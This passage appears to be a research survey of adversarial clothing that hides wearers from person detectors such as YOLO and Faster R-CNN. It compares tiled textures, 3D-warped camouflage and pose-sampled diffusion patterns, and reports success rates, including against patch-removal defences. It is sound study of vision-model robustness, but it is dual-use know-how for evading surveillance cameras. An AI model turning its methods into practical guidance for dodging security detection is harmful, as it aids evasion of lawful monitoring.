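As $u$ runs from 0 to $L-1$, the value $(a+u)\bmod L$ takes each number from 0 to $L-1$ exactly once, and the same holds for $v$. The window therefore contains every pixel of the tile once, in a cyclically shifted order. If a row of the tile reads ABCD, a window that starts at C reads CDAB. A larger window contains every pixel and repeats some of them, while a window half as wide and half as high contains a quarter of the tile.

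But a shifted copy may not be as good as the original. B and C are neighbours in the tile but sit at opposite ends of CDAB, so the window splits any shape that spans both. Only a window at least $2L-1$ pixels wide and high is sure to contain an unbroken copy.

Hu and colleagues measured how much this matters on flat images, using average precision (AP), which summarises how well a detector finds people across all confidence thresholds. An AP of 1 here means that YOLOv2 finds everyone it found in the unaltered photographs, so a lower AP is better for the wearer. The patch of Thys and colleagues lowered the AP to 0.352. When Hu and colleagues tiled that patch and cut out random patch-sized windows, the AP rose to 0.827, although every window contained the whole patch, shifted. Random windows of AdvTexture gave 0.362, because the search with toroidal cropping makes the pattern work at every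 shift.

Both steps contribute. The AP was 0.470 with the generator but no search for a tile, and 0.664 with toroidal cropping applied directly to the pixels of a 300-pixel tile and no generator. The second variant's windows were 150 pixels wide and showed only a quarter of the tile, which may explain part of the gap.

Repetition also makes the fabric less vulnerable to folds. If a shirt has a single patch, a fold across it hides a strip of the pattern that appears nowhere else. On a repeating fabric, the pattern continues beyond the fold at a different point in the cycle, and the hidden strip appears again one repeat further on. However, the proof above assumes flat cloth. On a worn garment, the repeats look narrow near the sides of the body, seams join panels at arbitrary points in the cycle, and if deep creases are closer together than the length of one repeat, no smooth stretch of fabric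 shows a whole tile.

### The garments on real people

Hu and colleagues made a separate pattern for each detector, printed the patterns on polyester and hired a tailor to make T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Two men and a woman wore the garments and turned slowly on the spot, 2 metres from the camera, in a laboratory and on a brick walkway. At 32 frames per video, this gave 192 frames per garment. The attack succeeded in a frame if no box above the confidence threshold had an IoU above 0.5 with the wearer. The researchers averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.7.

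| Detector | Mean ASR, AdvTexture T-shirt | Mean ASR, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv3 (frames shrunk by half) | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Mask R-CNN (a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects) | 85.5% | 0.0% |

The clothes worked much better when more fabric was visible. Against YOLOv2, the dress reached 89.3%, the T-shirt 77.1% and the skirt only 28.7%. The clothes also worked less well from the side, where the camera sees little cloth. The T-shirt's 77.1% differs from the 74.3% in the table but equals its score in the laboratory footage, so the comparison of garments probably leaves out the outdoor videos.

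Isolated patches did far worse than AdvTexture over a full turn. In the footage, the T-shirt patterns of Thys and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues left the AP at 0.995 and 1.000, while AdvTexture lowered it to 0.359. AP exaggerates the difference, because it hardly falls when a detector finds the wearer with less confidence but draws few false boxes. By mean ASR, both older patterns worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned. Tiling them helped, but their mean ASR stayed below 50% at almost every angle.

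The comparison somewhat favours AdvTexture, since Hu and colleagues copied the older patterns from the published papers instead of optimising them again. The test also creased the cloth very little, because someone turning slowly on the spot creases a T-shirt much less than someone walking. The figures are therefore better evidence that the fabric works when the wearer turns than when the wearer moves around.

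### Repeating other people's patterns

Wang and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They compared AdvTiles, their camouflage made of small learned tiles, with several older patterns in attacks on YOLOv5. They rendered a 3D person onto 1,216 test images with varied backgrounds, weather and light. They tested five of the older patterns both unchanged and repeated periodically over all the clothing.

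| Pattern | ASR, not repeated | ASR, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (the patch of Thys and colleagues) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch (a patch designed to look natural) | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| T-SEA (a patch designed to work on unfamiliar detectors) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal (a patch from 2026) | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |

Random camouflage scored 12.8%, so a single copy of AdvPatch did no better than an arbitrary busy print. Repeating the patterns raised the ASR of all five by 25 to 58 percentage points.

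The 39.1% entry for unrepeated AdvTexture is puzzling, since AdvTexture is designed to repeat. Wang and colleagues do not say how they placed it on the clothes, but by analogy with the other rows, they probably used a single unit of the texture as a patch. The repeated version, at 96.9%, corresponds to the fabric that Hu and colleagues printed, so the 39.1% should not be taken as a score for their garments.

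These results seem to contradict the flat test, in which tiling the patch of Thys and colleagues made it much weaker, but the two tests changed different things. Hu and colleagues kept the printed area the same and shifted its content, which only weakened the attack. Wang and colleagues enlarged the area from a patch to a whole outfit, and the gain from the extra area far outweighed the loss from cutting up the pattern. T-SEA was not optimised for shifts, yet its repeated version came within 3 points of AdvTexture's. At least in this digital test, coverage accounted for most of the effect, and toroidal cropping mattered less than the flat test suggests.

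A high ASR also doesn't rule out false boxes near the wearer. Repeated AdvReal had a precision of 8.4%, the share of the detector's "person" boxes that were correct. With a miss rate of 97.2% on 1,216 images, that is about 34 correct boxes and roughly 370 false ones. If many of these false boxes lie partly on the wearer, a guard watching the screen would still see a box near the person. Repeated AdvTexture had a precision of 63.4%, or only about 20 false boxes, so against YOLOv5 it mostly left no box. However, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* found that its score against Faster R-CNN depends heavily on the IoU threshold.

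### What the repetition costs

That 2023 paper calls AdvTexture very conspicuous and explains that a texture that has to repeat is hard to make look natural. A patch that resembles a dog's head may pass as an ordinary print on the front of a T-shirt, but not when it also covers the sleeves and back. In the paper's own test, 93 people rated pictures of eight T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). Two shirts with common textures scored 6.08 and 5.05, and the paper's adversarial camouflage scored 4.89. The other five adversarial patterns scored significantly lower.

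Repeating a tile of fixed size also makes the texture less effective at a distance. All the tiles shrink in the picture as the wearer walks away, so they become too small for the detector to resolve at about the same distance. The mean attack success rate (ASR) of the T-shirt aimed at YOLOv2 fell from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres.

A pattern can also appear too large, as happened in the tests on YOLOv3. YOLOv3 has three output branches, for small, medium and large boxes. In the training photographs, the medium branch produced 62.8% of the boxes above a confidence of 0.5, so the optimisation probably concentrated on that branch. The people in the test videos stood closer to the camera and appeared too large for it. Hu and colleagues therefore shrank every frame by half before detection. The 70.1% in the table above depends on this adjustment, which a wearer could not make to someone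 else's camera system.

Covering the whole garment also did not make the patterns work reliably on detectors they were not made for. The T-shirt that Hu and colleagues made for YOLOv2 scored 0% against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The shirt made for Faster R-CNN reached 61.7% against YOLOv2 but only 23.7% against YOLOv3.

### Defences that look for a patch

Such a conspicuous pattern should be easy to find, and several defences try to locate the suspicious region of an image and remove it before the detector runs. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have mostly tested these defences on patches of one standard size, with a side 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. Such a patch covers about 12% of a box that is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide.

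They tested the effect of patch size against feature norm clipping. This defence caps the strength of signals inside the network, since patches tend to produce unusually strong ones, and does not search for the patch itself. With a patch of the standard size, it kept the AP of Faster R-CNN above 53%, compared with 37.30% without it. They then enlarged the patch to 1.5 times the side length, so that it covered about a quarter of the same box, and optimised it against the defended detector. The defence no longer made a significant difference. Both sizes had 300 × 300 pixels, so the attack improved because the patch covered more of the person, not because it had more pixels to optimise.

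Zhang and colleagues optimised the print of a shirt and trousers on a 3D model, without requiring it to repeat. They shifted the print at random by up to a tenth of its size to allow for inaccurate tailoring and different bodies. They made one set of clothes to attack the undefended Faster R-CNN and another to attack three versions of it at once: undefended, with feature norm clipping, and after adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images). Two men wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of the camera. The table gives the physical ASR for both sets, with the confidence and IoU thresholds both set to 0.5.

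| Defence | What it does | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on altered images | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| Feature norm clipping | Caps strong internal signals | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Weakens areas with sharp pixel changes | 28.12% | 82.81% |
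| IDBD | Filters areas of high entropy (irregular detail) | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| Jedi | Finds high-entropy areas and paints over them | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| SAC | Outlines a patch with a trained network and removes it | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Finds a patch with a trained detector | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| APE | Clips unusual internal signals in suspicious areas | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| Defensive frame | Adds a trained border to the image | 72.66% | 81.25% |

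The abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector, but the results table gives 96.09%. All the table's figures are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was computed from 128 frames.

Removing a patch helps only if enough of the person remains for the detector to recognise. Enough remains after removing a square on the chest, but a defence that finds the whole pattern on a patterned outfit also deletes most of the body. SAC appears to have done this in the digital tests, where it lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN from 88.52% to 48.46% on clothes with a harmless random texture. For every set of real clothes, the ASR with SAC or NAPGuard was identical to that of the undefended detector, so both defences probably failed to recognise the garments as patches.

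Size alone did not defeat every defence. Adversarial training, local gradient smoothing and IDBD limited the success rates of clothes made against the undefended detector to between 5% and 28%. Only the set made against three versions of the detector beat all nine defences, partly because two of those versions used adversarial training and feature norm clipping, which were among the nine. The set also beat the other seven, which played no part in the optimisation, so a wearer need not know exactly which defence a camera uses. But an adversarially trained detector would still often detect a wearer whose clothes were made with access only to the undefended one. Zhang and colleagues give no physical test results for ordinary clothes, so some of the misses under each defence may not be due to the pattern.

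Adding a thermal camera is another possible defence, but clothing can also evade detectors that use both visible and thermal images. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined printed fabric with pieces of aluminium film and report an average attack success rate against these detectors of 99.6% in digital tests and 71.0% in physical tests.

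None of the nine defences was trained on adversarial clothes. The adversarially trained detector was the strongest of them against the final set, even though the pixels in its training images had each been changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, a far subtler change than a brightly patterned outfit. Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method for detectors that targets physical attacks. The natural next test would be to train a detector on pictures of people in full-coverage patterns, which might be easier to learn because they are conspicuous.

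## Warping the print on a 3D garment

A year after *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, several of the same researchers used the 3D model they had avoided in that paper. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, by Hu, Chu and colleagues, describes AdvCaT (adversarial camouflage texture), a pattern that covers a T-shirt and trousers and resembles ordinary camouflage. The researchers distort the print and the garment at random during the optimisation instead of simulating fabric, so the pattern has to work on many slightly different versions of the same clothes.

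### From the garment to the loss

A garment mesh is a 3D model of a garment made of small triangles. Its colours come from a texture map, a flat image on which every corner of every triangle has a fixed position. Hu, Chu and colleagues built their T-shirt and trousers in Clo3D, a clothing design program that assembles garments from flat pieces of cloth. The texture map is therefore laid out like a sewing pattern, with the front, back and sleeves as separate shapes and blank space between them.

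A differentiable renderer draws the dressed figure. It follows a line from the camera through each pixel to the first triangle that the line meets, and writes the meeting point $P$ as a weighted average of the triangle's corners:

$$P=w_1V_1+w_2V_2+w_3V_3,\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1$$

The weights are the point's barycentric coordinates. The renderer applies them to the positions of the same three corners on the texture map to find where the pixel gets its colour. That colour is a mixture of a few neighbouring texture pixels, so the renderer can also compute how the image would change if any of them changed.

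The program pastes the figure onto one of 376 background photographs at a random size and position, varies the contrast and brightness, and runs the detector. The loss is the confidence of the predicted box that has the highest IoU with the true box. Its gradient passes back through the detector and the renderer to the pattern.

Working in 3D removes several shortcomings of flat warps. When the figure turns, the far side of the chest narrows and disappears at the correct rate, and an arm can hide part of the print. Directional and point lights make one side of the shirt darker than the other. The program also samples camera angles adaptively, choosing more often those at which the detector still detects a person with high confidence.

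### A camouflage pattern with movable borders

Hu, Chu and colleagues imitate digital camouflage, which consists of small rectangular blocks in a few colours. The blocks clump into patches that look roughly like polygons, so the researchers describe the pattern with a Voronoi diagram, which divides a plane among control points by assigning each spot to the nearest one. They give each control point a colour, and moving the points changes the borders between patches.

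A strict nearest-point rule would give the optimisation no gradient, because a pixel's colour would stay the same until a border jumped across it. The researchers therefore use a soft version. For a pixel at $x$, colour $i$ has the probability

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the $j$-th control point of colour $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how blurred the borders are. Suppose a pixel lies 1 unit from a green point and 2 units from a brown one, with no others nearby. With $\alpha=1$ it is green with probability 73%. With $\alpha=0.25$ the figure is 98%, which is close to the strict rule. The program then averages the probabilities over small squares.

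Each pixel still needs one definite colour. A method called the Gumbel-softmax supplies it in a form that has a gradient:

$$c(x)=\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{g_i+\log p_i(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

The $c_i$ are the palette colours and the $g_i$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the colour with the largest $g_i+\log p_i$ would select each colour with exactly its probability $p_i$. The softmax instead mixes the colours, giving the most weight to the one with the largest sum. At the training value $\tau=0.3$, if there are only two colours and one has a sum larger by 1, that colour makes up about 97% of the mixture. For testing and printing, the program picks a single colour per pixel.

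If the $g_i$ were purely random, the optimisation could change only the positions of the control points. Hu, Chu and colleagues made them partly adjustable:

$$g_i=-\log\left(-\log\left((1-\lambda)\,u_i^{fix}+\lambda\,u_i^{train}\right)\right)$$

Here $u_i^{fix}$ is a random number drawn once and $u_i^{train}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the optimisation sets. A larger $\lambda$ lets $u_i^{train}$ override the Voronoi patches in individual pixels. The attack grew stronger as $\lambda$ increased, but the result looked less like camouflage, so the researchers chose 0.7. The conference version swaps the two weights, which contradicts the reported effect of $\lambda$. Another loss term pushes control points of the same colour apart, since crowded points produce very small patches.

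The finished pattern can contain only the palette's colours, which makes it easier to print than one whose pixels can be any colour. Like Xu and colleagues, the researchers fitted a formula for how colours change on fabric. Theirs is a polynomial of degree 6, based on 729 printed colours, with 84 coefficients for each of red, green and blue. They tried several palettes, and every one reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 97% in the digital test against Faster R-CNN, so a wearer would have some choice of colours.

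The restriction also limits the attack. Wang and colleagues object that a limited set of control points determines each region only indirectly, which makes fine detail within it hard to adjust. They use tiles to try to regain that control. Zhang and colleagues, who were not concerned with how the clothes looked, kept the 3D pipeline but dropped the camouflage and optimised the texture map pixel by pixel.

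### What the 93 raters saw

AdvCaT's naturalness rating of 4.89 out of 7 is best compared with the 5.05 for an ordinary camouflage shirt. The gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.2 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent. Among the other adversarial patterns, the patch designed to look natural scored 2.54, the patch of Thys and colleagues 2.05, the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues 1.75, and the two versions of AdvTexture 1.72 and 1.69.

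The raters were 18 to 57 years old and saw all the prints on the same computer-made T-shirt, in random order on one page. Their ratings are good evidence that people accept the pattern as camouflage, but weaker evidence about passers-by, who would also see matching camouflage trousers and would not have seven other shirts for comparison. The shirt with an ordinary non-camouflage texture scored a full point above either camouflage, so part of AdvCaT's lower naturalness score comes from the choice of camouflage.

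### Why a flat warp fails on a sewing pattern

Distorting a texture map to imitate shifting cloth can put the wrong parts of the map on the garment. When Hu, Chu and colleagues mildly sheared a map along its vertical axis before wrapping it around the figure, black from the map's blank space appeared on the front of the rendered shirt, and orange from the back panel appeared on the sleeves.

A made-up layout with rectangular pieces shows how this happens. The front panel runs from 0 to 50 cm across and from 0 to 70 cm up. The back panel has the same height and runs from 55 to 105 cm across. A sleeve lies above the back panel, from 60 to 100 cm across and from 75 to 95 cm up. Shearing the map by less than 6 degrees gives the point $(x,y)$ the colour originally at $(x,\,y-0.1x)$.

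- The point (40, 2), near the hem of the front, takes its colour from (40, −2). This lies below the panel, so the point turns black.
- The point (80, 77), on the sleeve, takes its colour from (80, 69). This lies on the back panel, so the back's colour appears on the arm.

On a real shirt, the cloth beyond the edge of a sleeve is the piece sewn to it, but the distance between two pieces on the layout depends only on how they were arranged for printing.

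### Two layouts of the same shirt

Hu, Chu and colleagues solve this by keeping two flat layouts of each garment.

The *geometrically plausible projection* (GeoProj) is the sewing pattern. Within each triangle, distances on the layout match distances on the 3D garment, so a tailor can print the pieces, cut them out and sew them together. Because the seams are open, points that touch on the shirt may lie far apart on the layout.

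The *topologically plausible projection* (TopoProj) is a flat layout in which two points are adjacent exactly when they are adjacent on the garment. A T-shirt can be flattened this way because it is a single surface with four openings. For example, the hem can be stretched into a wide outer ring, with the neck and sleeves as holes inside it. The flattening distorts distances, so the layout cannot be used as a sewing pattern, and a print made on it would be very coarse in some places and fine in others.

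To get from the sewing pattern to the joined layout, the researchers bend the flat pieces into a suitable starting arrangement and then close the seams by a process they call zipping. It treats the mesh like a sheet of springs. Points that belong together at a seam attract each other, while every triangle resists losing its shape. The restoring force on point $i$ and the resulting movement are

$$F_i=\sum_k\frac{\Delta_{i,k}}{h_{i,k}},\qquad x_i\leftarrow x_i+\beta F_i$$

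The sum runs over the triangles $k$ that meet at the point. $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the displacement that would return the point to its place in the undeformed triangle, and $h_{i,k}$ is the triangle's height at that point. As a triangle gets flatter, $h_{i,k}$ shrinks and the force grows, which helps stop the triangle from flipping over.

The step size $\beta$ also keeps triangles from overturning. At each step, the program works out how far the points could move before some triangle collapsed into a line, and moves them at most half that far. Overturned triangles would overlap their neighbours, and one spot on the layout could then belong to two places on the shirt. The zipping closes each sleeve into a tube, joins front to back and attaches the sleeves to the body.

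### Carrying a pixel across a seam

Rendering maps each pixel from the sewing pattern to the joined layout and back. In the made-up shirt from above, one triangle at the right-hand edge of the front panel has corners at (48, 30), (50, 30) and (50, 32). Across the side seam, a triangle on the back panel has corners at (55, 30), (57, 32) and (55, 32). Suppose that zipping places the front triangle at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the back triangle at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that they share an edge.

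| Step | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the point A on the sewing pattern and its weights in its triangle | A = (49.6, 31.0), weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| 2 | Uses the same weights to find the matching point B on the joined layout | B = (0.3, 0.5) |
| 3 | Moves B to C with a random thin-plate spline (TPS) | C = (0.7, 0.7) |
| 4 | Finds the triangle that contains C, and the weights of C in it | Back triangle, weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
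| 5 | Uses these weights to find D on the sewing pattern, and reads the colour there | D = (55.8, 31.4) |

The pixel on the front of the shirt now shows print from 0.8 cm inside the back panel, as if the shirt had slipped round the body a little. The blank strip between the panels never appears. If $G$ and $T$ are the maps from the garment to the sewing pattern and to the joined layout, and $W$ is the random warp, the whole detour is

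$$D=G\,T^{-1}\,W\,T\,G^{-1}(A)$$

For a given warp, D is fixed, so the gradient reaches the texture map as easily as without the detour.

The spline in step 3 has the same form as the one Xu and colleagues fitted to their checkerboard, but its control points move by random amounts. The program samples each movement in polar coordinates, as a change in radius and a change in angle. On a ring-shaped layout centred on the neck, changing the angle slides the print round the body, and changing the radius slides it up or down.

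### Moving the mesh as well

The detour changes which part of the print each pixel shows but leaves the shirt's outline the same. A separate warp changes the shape. Hu, Chu and colleagues place control points in the space around the figure, move them at random and use a 3D version of the spline to shift every vertex of the mesh smoothly. The print stays attached to its triangles while the surface bulges, leans or narrows. Their illustration shows the body and clothes deforming together.

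Both warps take little computation compared with simulating how cloth moves. In their conference slides, the researchers present warping the texture during rendering as a substitute for simulating how the vertices move.

### Four training variants

To find out which warp matters, Hu, Chu and colleagues optimised four patterns against Faster R-CNN: one with no mesh warp, one with only the 3D spline, one with only the texture warp, and one with both. They tested each at four strengths of deformation. The numbers below are the largest random movements of the control points. The paper doesn't give their units.

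| Deformation in the test | Radius | Angle | 3D spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild (same as in training) | 0.1 | 50 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 65 | 0.22 |
| Huge | 0.1 | 80 | 0.30 |

The researchers plotted the results as curves without listing the values. The pattern trained without warps lost much of its ASR as the deformation grew. Training with the 3D spline alone helped, but the ASR still dropped considerably under huge deformation. With the texture warp alone, the ASR stayed high throughout, and adding the 3D spline improved it only slightly.

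This ranking is weaker evidence about real clothes than it seems, because the test deformations come from the same two random procedures as the training ones, mostly with wider ranges. Even the "huge" setting uses only 1.6 times the training range for the angle and twice the range for the 3D spline, and the radius range doesn't change. A pattern trained on texture warps should do well on more texture warps. The result does show that the attack tolerates somewhat larger deformations than those in its training, which wasn't guaranteed.

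In a fifth, more independent test, Hu, Chu and colleagues put the same patterns on a different 3D person that had not been used in the optimisation, and applied no deformation. The four variants ranked in the same order. The random warps were not designed to imitate how clothes fit a new body, so they evidently keep the pattern from depending on the exact shape of one mesh.

### The printed clothes

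For the physical test, the researchers printed three sets of clothes: a random camouflage, AdvCaT optimised without the mesh warps, and AdvCaT optimised with both warps. Three actors turned slowly in a circle, 3 metres from a camera mounted 1.55 metres above the ground, once indoors and once outdoors. The researchers took 32 frames from each video, or 192 per set of clothes. A frame counted as a success if Faster R-CNN produced no person box with a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the wearer. This IoU threshold makes the test stricter than the usual threshold of 0.5 would.

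| Clothes | ASR | Frames out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 0.00% | 0 |
| AdvCaT without mesh warps | 19.27% | 37 |
| AdvCaT with both mesh warps | 85.94% | 165 |

The 67-point difference is far too large to be an accident of which frames the researchers picked. It is also much larger than the 20 or 21 points that Xu and colleagues' measured warps added in their physical tests. The two experiments used different patterns, garments and movements, so the comparison does not show that random warps are better. But the result does bear on whether a designer has to measure real cloth at all, which the checkerboard experiment left open. The clothes mostly failed without random smooth warps and mostly worked with them, and those warps required no filming or checkerboard.

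The random camouflage control shows that camouflage alone does not confuse this detector. Lighting made hardly any difference, with 83 successes in 96 frames indoors and 82 outdoors.

However, each figure comes from a single set of clothes. Hu, Chu and colleagues did not print the two variants that use only one of the warps, so the physical test does not show which warp the result depends on. The actors were all between 175 and 178 cm tall, and the researchers report no test on a noticeably larger or smaller wearer.

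In digital tests against the detectors they were made for, AdvCaT patterns scored 99.36% on Faster R-CNN, 94.53% on YOLOv3 and 88.77% on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. Scores on other detectors varied widely. The pattern made for Faster R-CNN scored 92.22% on the closely related Mask R-CNN and 65.11% on Deformable DETR, but only 28.21% on YOLOv3. (The main text gives 23.26% for YOLOv3, but the appendix lists that as the score of the pattern made for Deformable DETR.) Later papers report much lower scores for AdvCaT under their own conditions.

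### How close the warps come to cloth

The texture warp is good at representing one kind of movement, in which the garment slips, twists or stretches over the body. Print from the back can move round to the front at the seams. The warp also accounts for differences in fit, because a shirt that hangs a few centimetres lower on the wearer than on the 3D figure looks to the camera much like a shirt whose print has slid down.

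This is probably why the warps helped so much in a test that creased the cloth very little. Filming an actor who turns slowly on the spot mostly tests whether the pattern works on a sewn garment, on a real body and from every viewing angle. Optimising a pattern on one undistorted mesh never exposes it to a shift of even a centimetre. Zhang and colleagues later added a random shift to the same pipeline, which brings in extra print from beyond the edge of the map, whereas the seam-crossing warp would bring in print from the neighbouring panel.

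Hu, Chu and colleagues chose ranges for the random movements but did not measure how well the warps match real fabric, nor did they compare the distorted shirts with photographs of worn ones. The ranges also do not depend on the material, so they would be the same for a stiff denim shirt and a limp silk one, although the denim would hardly stretch and the silk would slide about.

None of these splines produces creases. The random splines, like those measured from the checkerboard, can squeeze the print but can't hide a strip of it. The 3D spline is just as smooth and produces broad bulges where cloth would form narrow folds. The renderer handles light correctly on the surfaces it is given, but without folds in them it can't produce the dark lines that creases cause.

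The simulated body also doesn't push against the clothes. When a person raises an arm, the sleeve slides up, the side of the shirt tightens and the hem lifts on one side. These changes happen together and always in the same direction. The random warps don't link the hem's movement to the arm's, and the figure never raises its arm. In the physical test, the actors only turned around. The slides include a video of a wearer twisting the upper body, but the paper gives no ASR for that movement.

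In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) mainly object that thin-plate splines in two or three dimensions reproduce only minor distortions of clothing, and that a static figure leaves out the effect of the wearer's pose. A pattern that has appeared only on one standing figure may well fail when the wearer sits or bends, since different parts of the print are then visible, at different angles to the camera.

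## Posed body models learned from images or motion data

AdvCaT's random warps distort the clothes on a figure in a fixed pose. Other researchers vary the pose, using body models fitted to video of a person or driven by human motion data. Many of these models build on SMPL, a standard 3D model of the human body. SMPL represents a pose as 72 numbers, three for the rotation of each of 24 joints.

### A moving person rebuilt from video

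Li and colleagues wanted to put a new print on a real person's clothes in poses that no camera had recorded. A neural radiance field (NeRF) can show a filmed person from new viewpoints. It is a network that gives each point in space a colour and a density (how opaque the point is), and a renderer combines these along every line of sight. The print is hard to change because the shirt's colours are stored in the network's weights. With three such models of moving people, Li and colleagues took between 15 minutes and 5 hours to edit the clothes in one image.

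They therefore turned to a model by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *UV Volumes for Real-time Rendering of Editable Free-view Human Performance*, which keeps the colours out of the 3D part. Its network gives each point a density and a feature, a list of numbers that encodes where on the body surface the point lies. The renderer adds up the features along a line of sight:

$$F=\sum_{i}T_i\left(1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}\right)f_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j\Big)$$

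Here $f_i$ is the feature at the $i$-th point on the line, $\sigma_i$ its density, $\delta_i$ the distance to the next point, and $T_i$ the share of light that gets past the points in front. If the first point on a raised arm has $\sigma\delta=2$, it supplies $1-e^{-2}$, or 86%, of the sum, and the points behind it supply the other 14%, so the arm largely hides the chest behind it.

A small network converts the sum into one of 24 body parts and a pair of coordinates within that part. The colour comes from a separate flat texture for each part, so replacing these textures changes the person's clothes. To produce a new pose, Chen and colleagues move an SMPL body into that pose, and the network computes the densities from codes attached to the body's surface. They trained on footage from 3 to 26 synchronised cameras, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues report that a short video of the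 wearer is enough for their physical attack.

The attack fills the textures with repeated copies of one pattern and bends them with a random thin-plate spline. Editing an image then takes less than half a second. For a given pose and camera, the position of every pixel on the print is fixed, so the gradient reaches the pattern without passing through the body model.

### Drawing poses at random

The training poses come from two sources. One network estimates the SMPL poses in the wearer's video, and a public collection of annotated photographs, MPII, adds others. Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to all of them and draw new poses from it:

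$$\theta=a\tanh(u)+b,\qquad p(u)=\sum_{k}\omega_k\,\mathcal N\big(u;\ \mu_k,\ \sigma_k^2 I\big)$$

Because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, the constants $a$ and $b$ keep every joint angle within its allowed range. In each training pass, the program draws 100 poses and combines them with random lights, backgrounds and camera positions. The camera can be anywhere around the person and up to 30 degrees above. The attack then lowers the detector's average confidence over the resulting images. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) with pose as one of the random transformations.

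The term $\sigma_k^2 I$ makes the angles within one cluster vary independently. Someone who sits down bends both the hip and the knee, but the mixture can bend one without the other, so it probably produces some poses that nobody adopts. It also produces only single poses, not the movement between them.

To test the effect of pose sampling, Li and colleagues rendered five people in 1,000 poses drawn from the mixture. They set the confidence and IoU thresholds to 0.5.

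| Poses used in training | ASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pose | 25.50% | 28.45% |
| Poses from video frames | 85.60% | 84.20% |
| Poses drawn from the mixture | 92.75% | 90.40% |

Varying the pose raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 60 points. The smaller gain from the mixture over the video frames is less convincing because the test poses came from the same mixture. On five recorded motion sequences not used in training, the ASR averaged 79%.

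### Choosing patterns with a diffusion model

Li and colleagues generate the pattern with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. They keep the model's weights fixed and optimise only the starting noise, not the pattern's pixels directly, so every candidate pattern is one the model can generate. They first use a swarm of 50 candidates to search for a good starting point, then refine it with gradient descent.

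Earlier attacks with diffusion models added some noise to an existing picture and then removed it, which kept the result close to the original. Li and colleagues start from pure noise, which allows larger changes. They also switch off classifier-free guidance, which pulls the picture towards a text prompt. With prompts such as "dog" or "horse", guidance gave more natural pictures, but the detector's confidence fell more slowly and the final attack was weaker.

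Li and colleagues chose this method mainly to fool detectors that the attack had no access to. A pattern made for Faster R-CNN reached an ASR of 49.5% on YOLOv8, and one made for YOLOv3 reached 58.55%. These are digital results at an IoU threshold of 0.1, with pose sampling switched off in both training and testing, so they measure how well a pattern transfers to an unfamiliar detector when the wearer keeps one pose. No variant optimises pixels directly under sampled poses, so the diffusion model's contribution remains uncertain.

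### The clothes from UV-Attack

For the physical test, Li and colleagues filmed five people, adapted the pattern to them, and had it made into long-sleeved tops and trousers. They report an ASR of 85% in free poses, compared with 25% for AdvCaT. On Faster R-CNN, the ASR was 82% in the comparison of detectors, 80 to 84% in one-minute videos from a hallway, a lawn and a library, and 92 to 98% in six other scenes with 100 frames each. The same clothes reached 78% on Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR.

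When Li and colleagues optimised a pattern on one person and tested it digitally on another, the attack success rate dropped by 20 to 35%, which they attribute to differences in build and in how people move. Clothes whose pattern wasn't optimised for the wearer might therefore do worse than those in the physical test.

### A dressed mesh that walks

A roadside camera looks down on pedestrians and films them continuously. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed a pattern for this situation. They start from a mesh of a clothed person and animate it with linear blend skinning, a technique that *PhySkin* (2026) describes as common in video games. Every vertex of the mesh follows the bones in fixed proportions:

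$$v'=\sum_j w_j\,T_j(\theta)\,v,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

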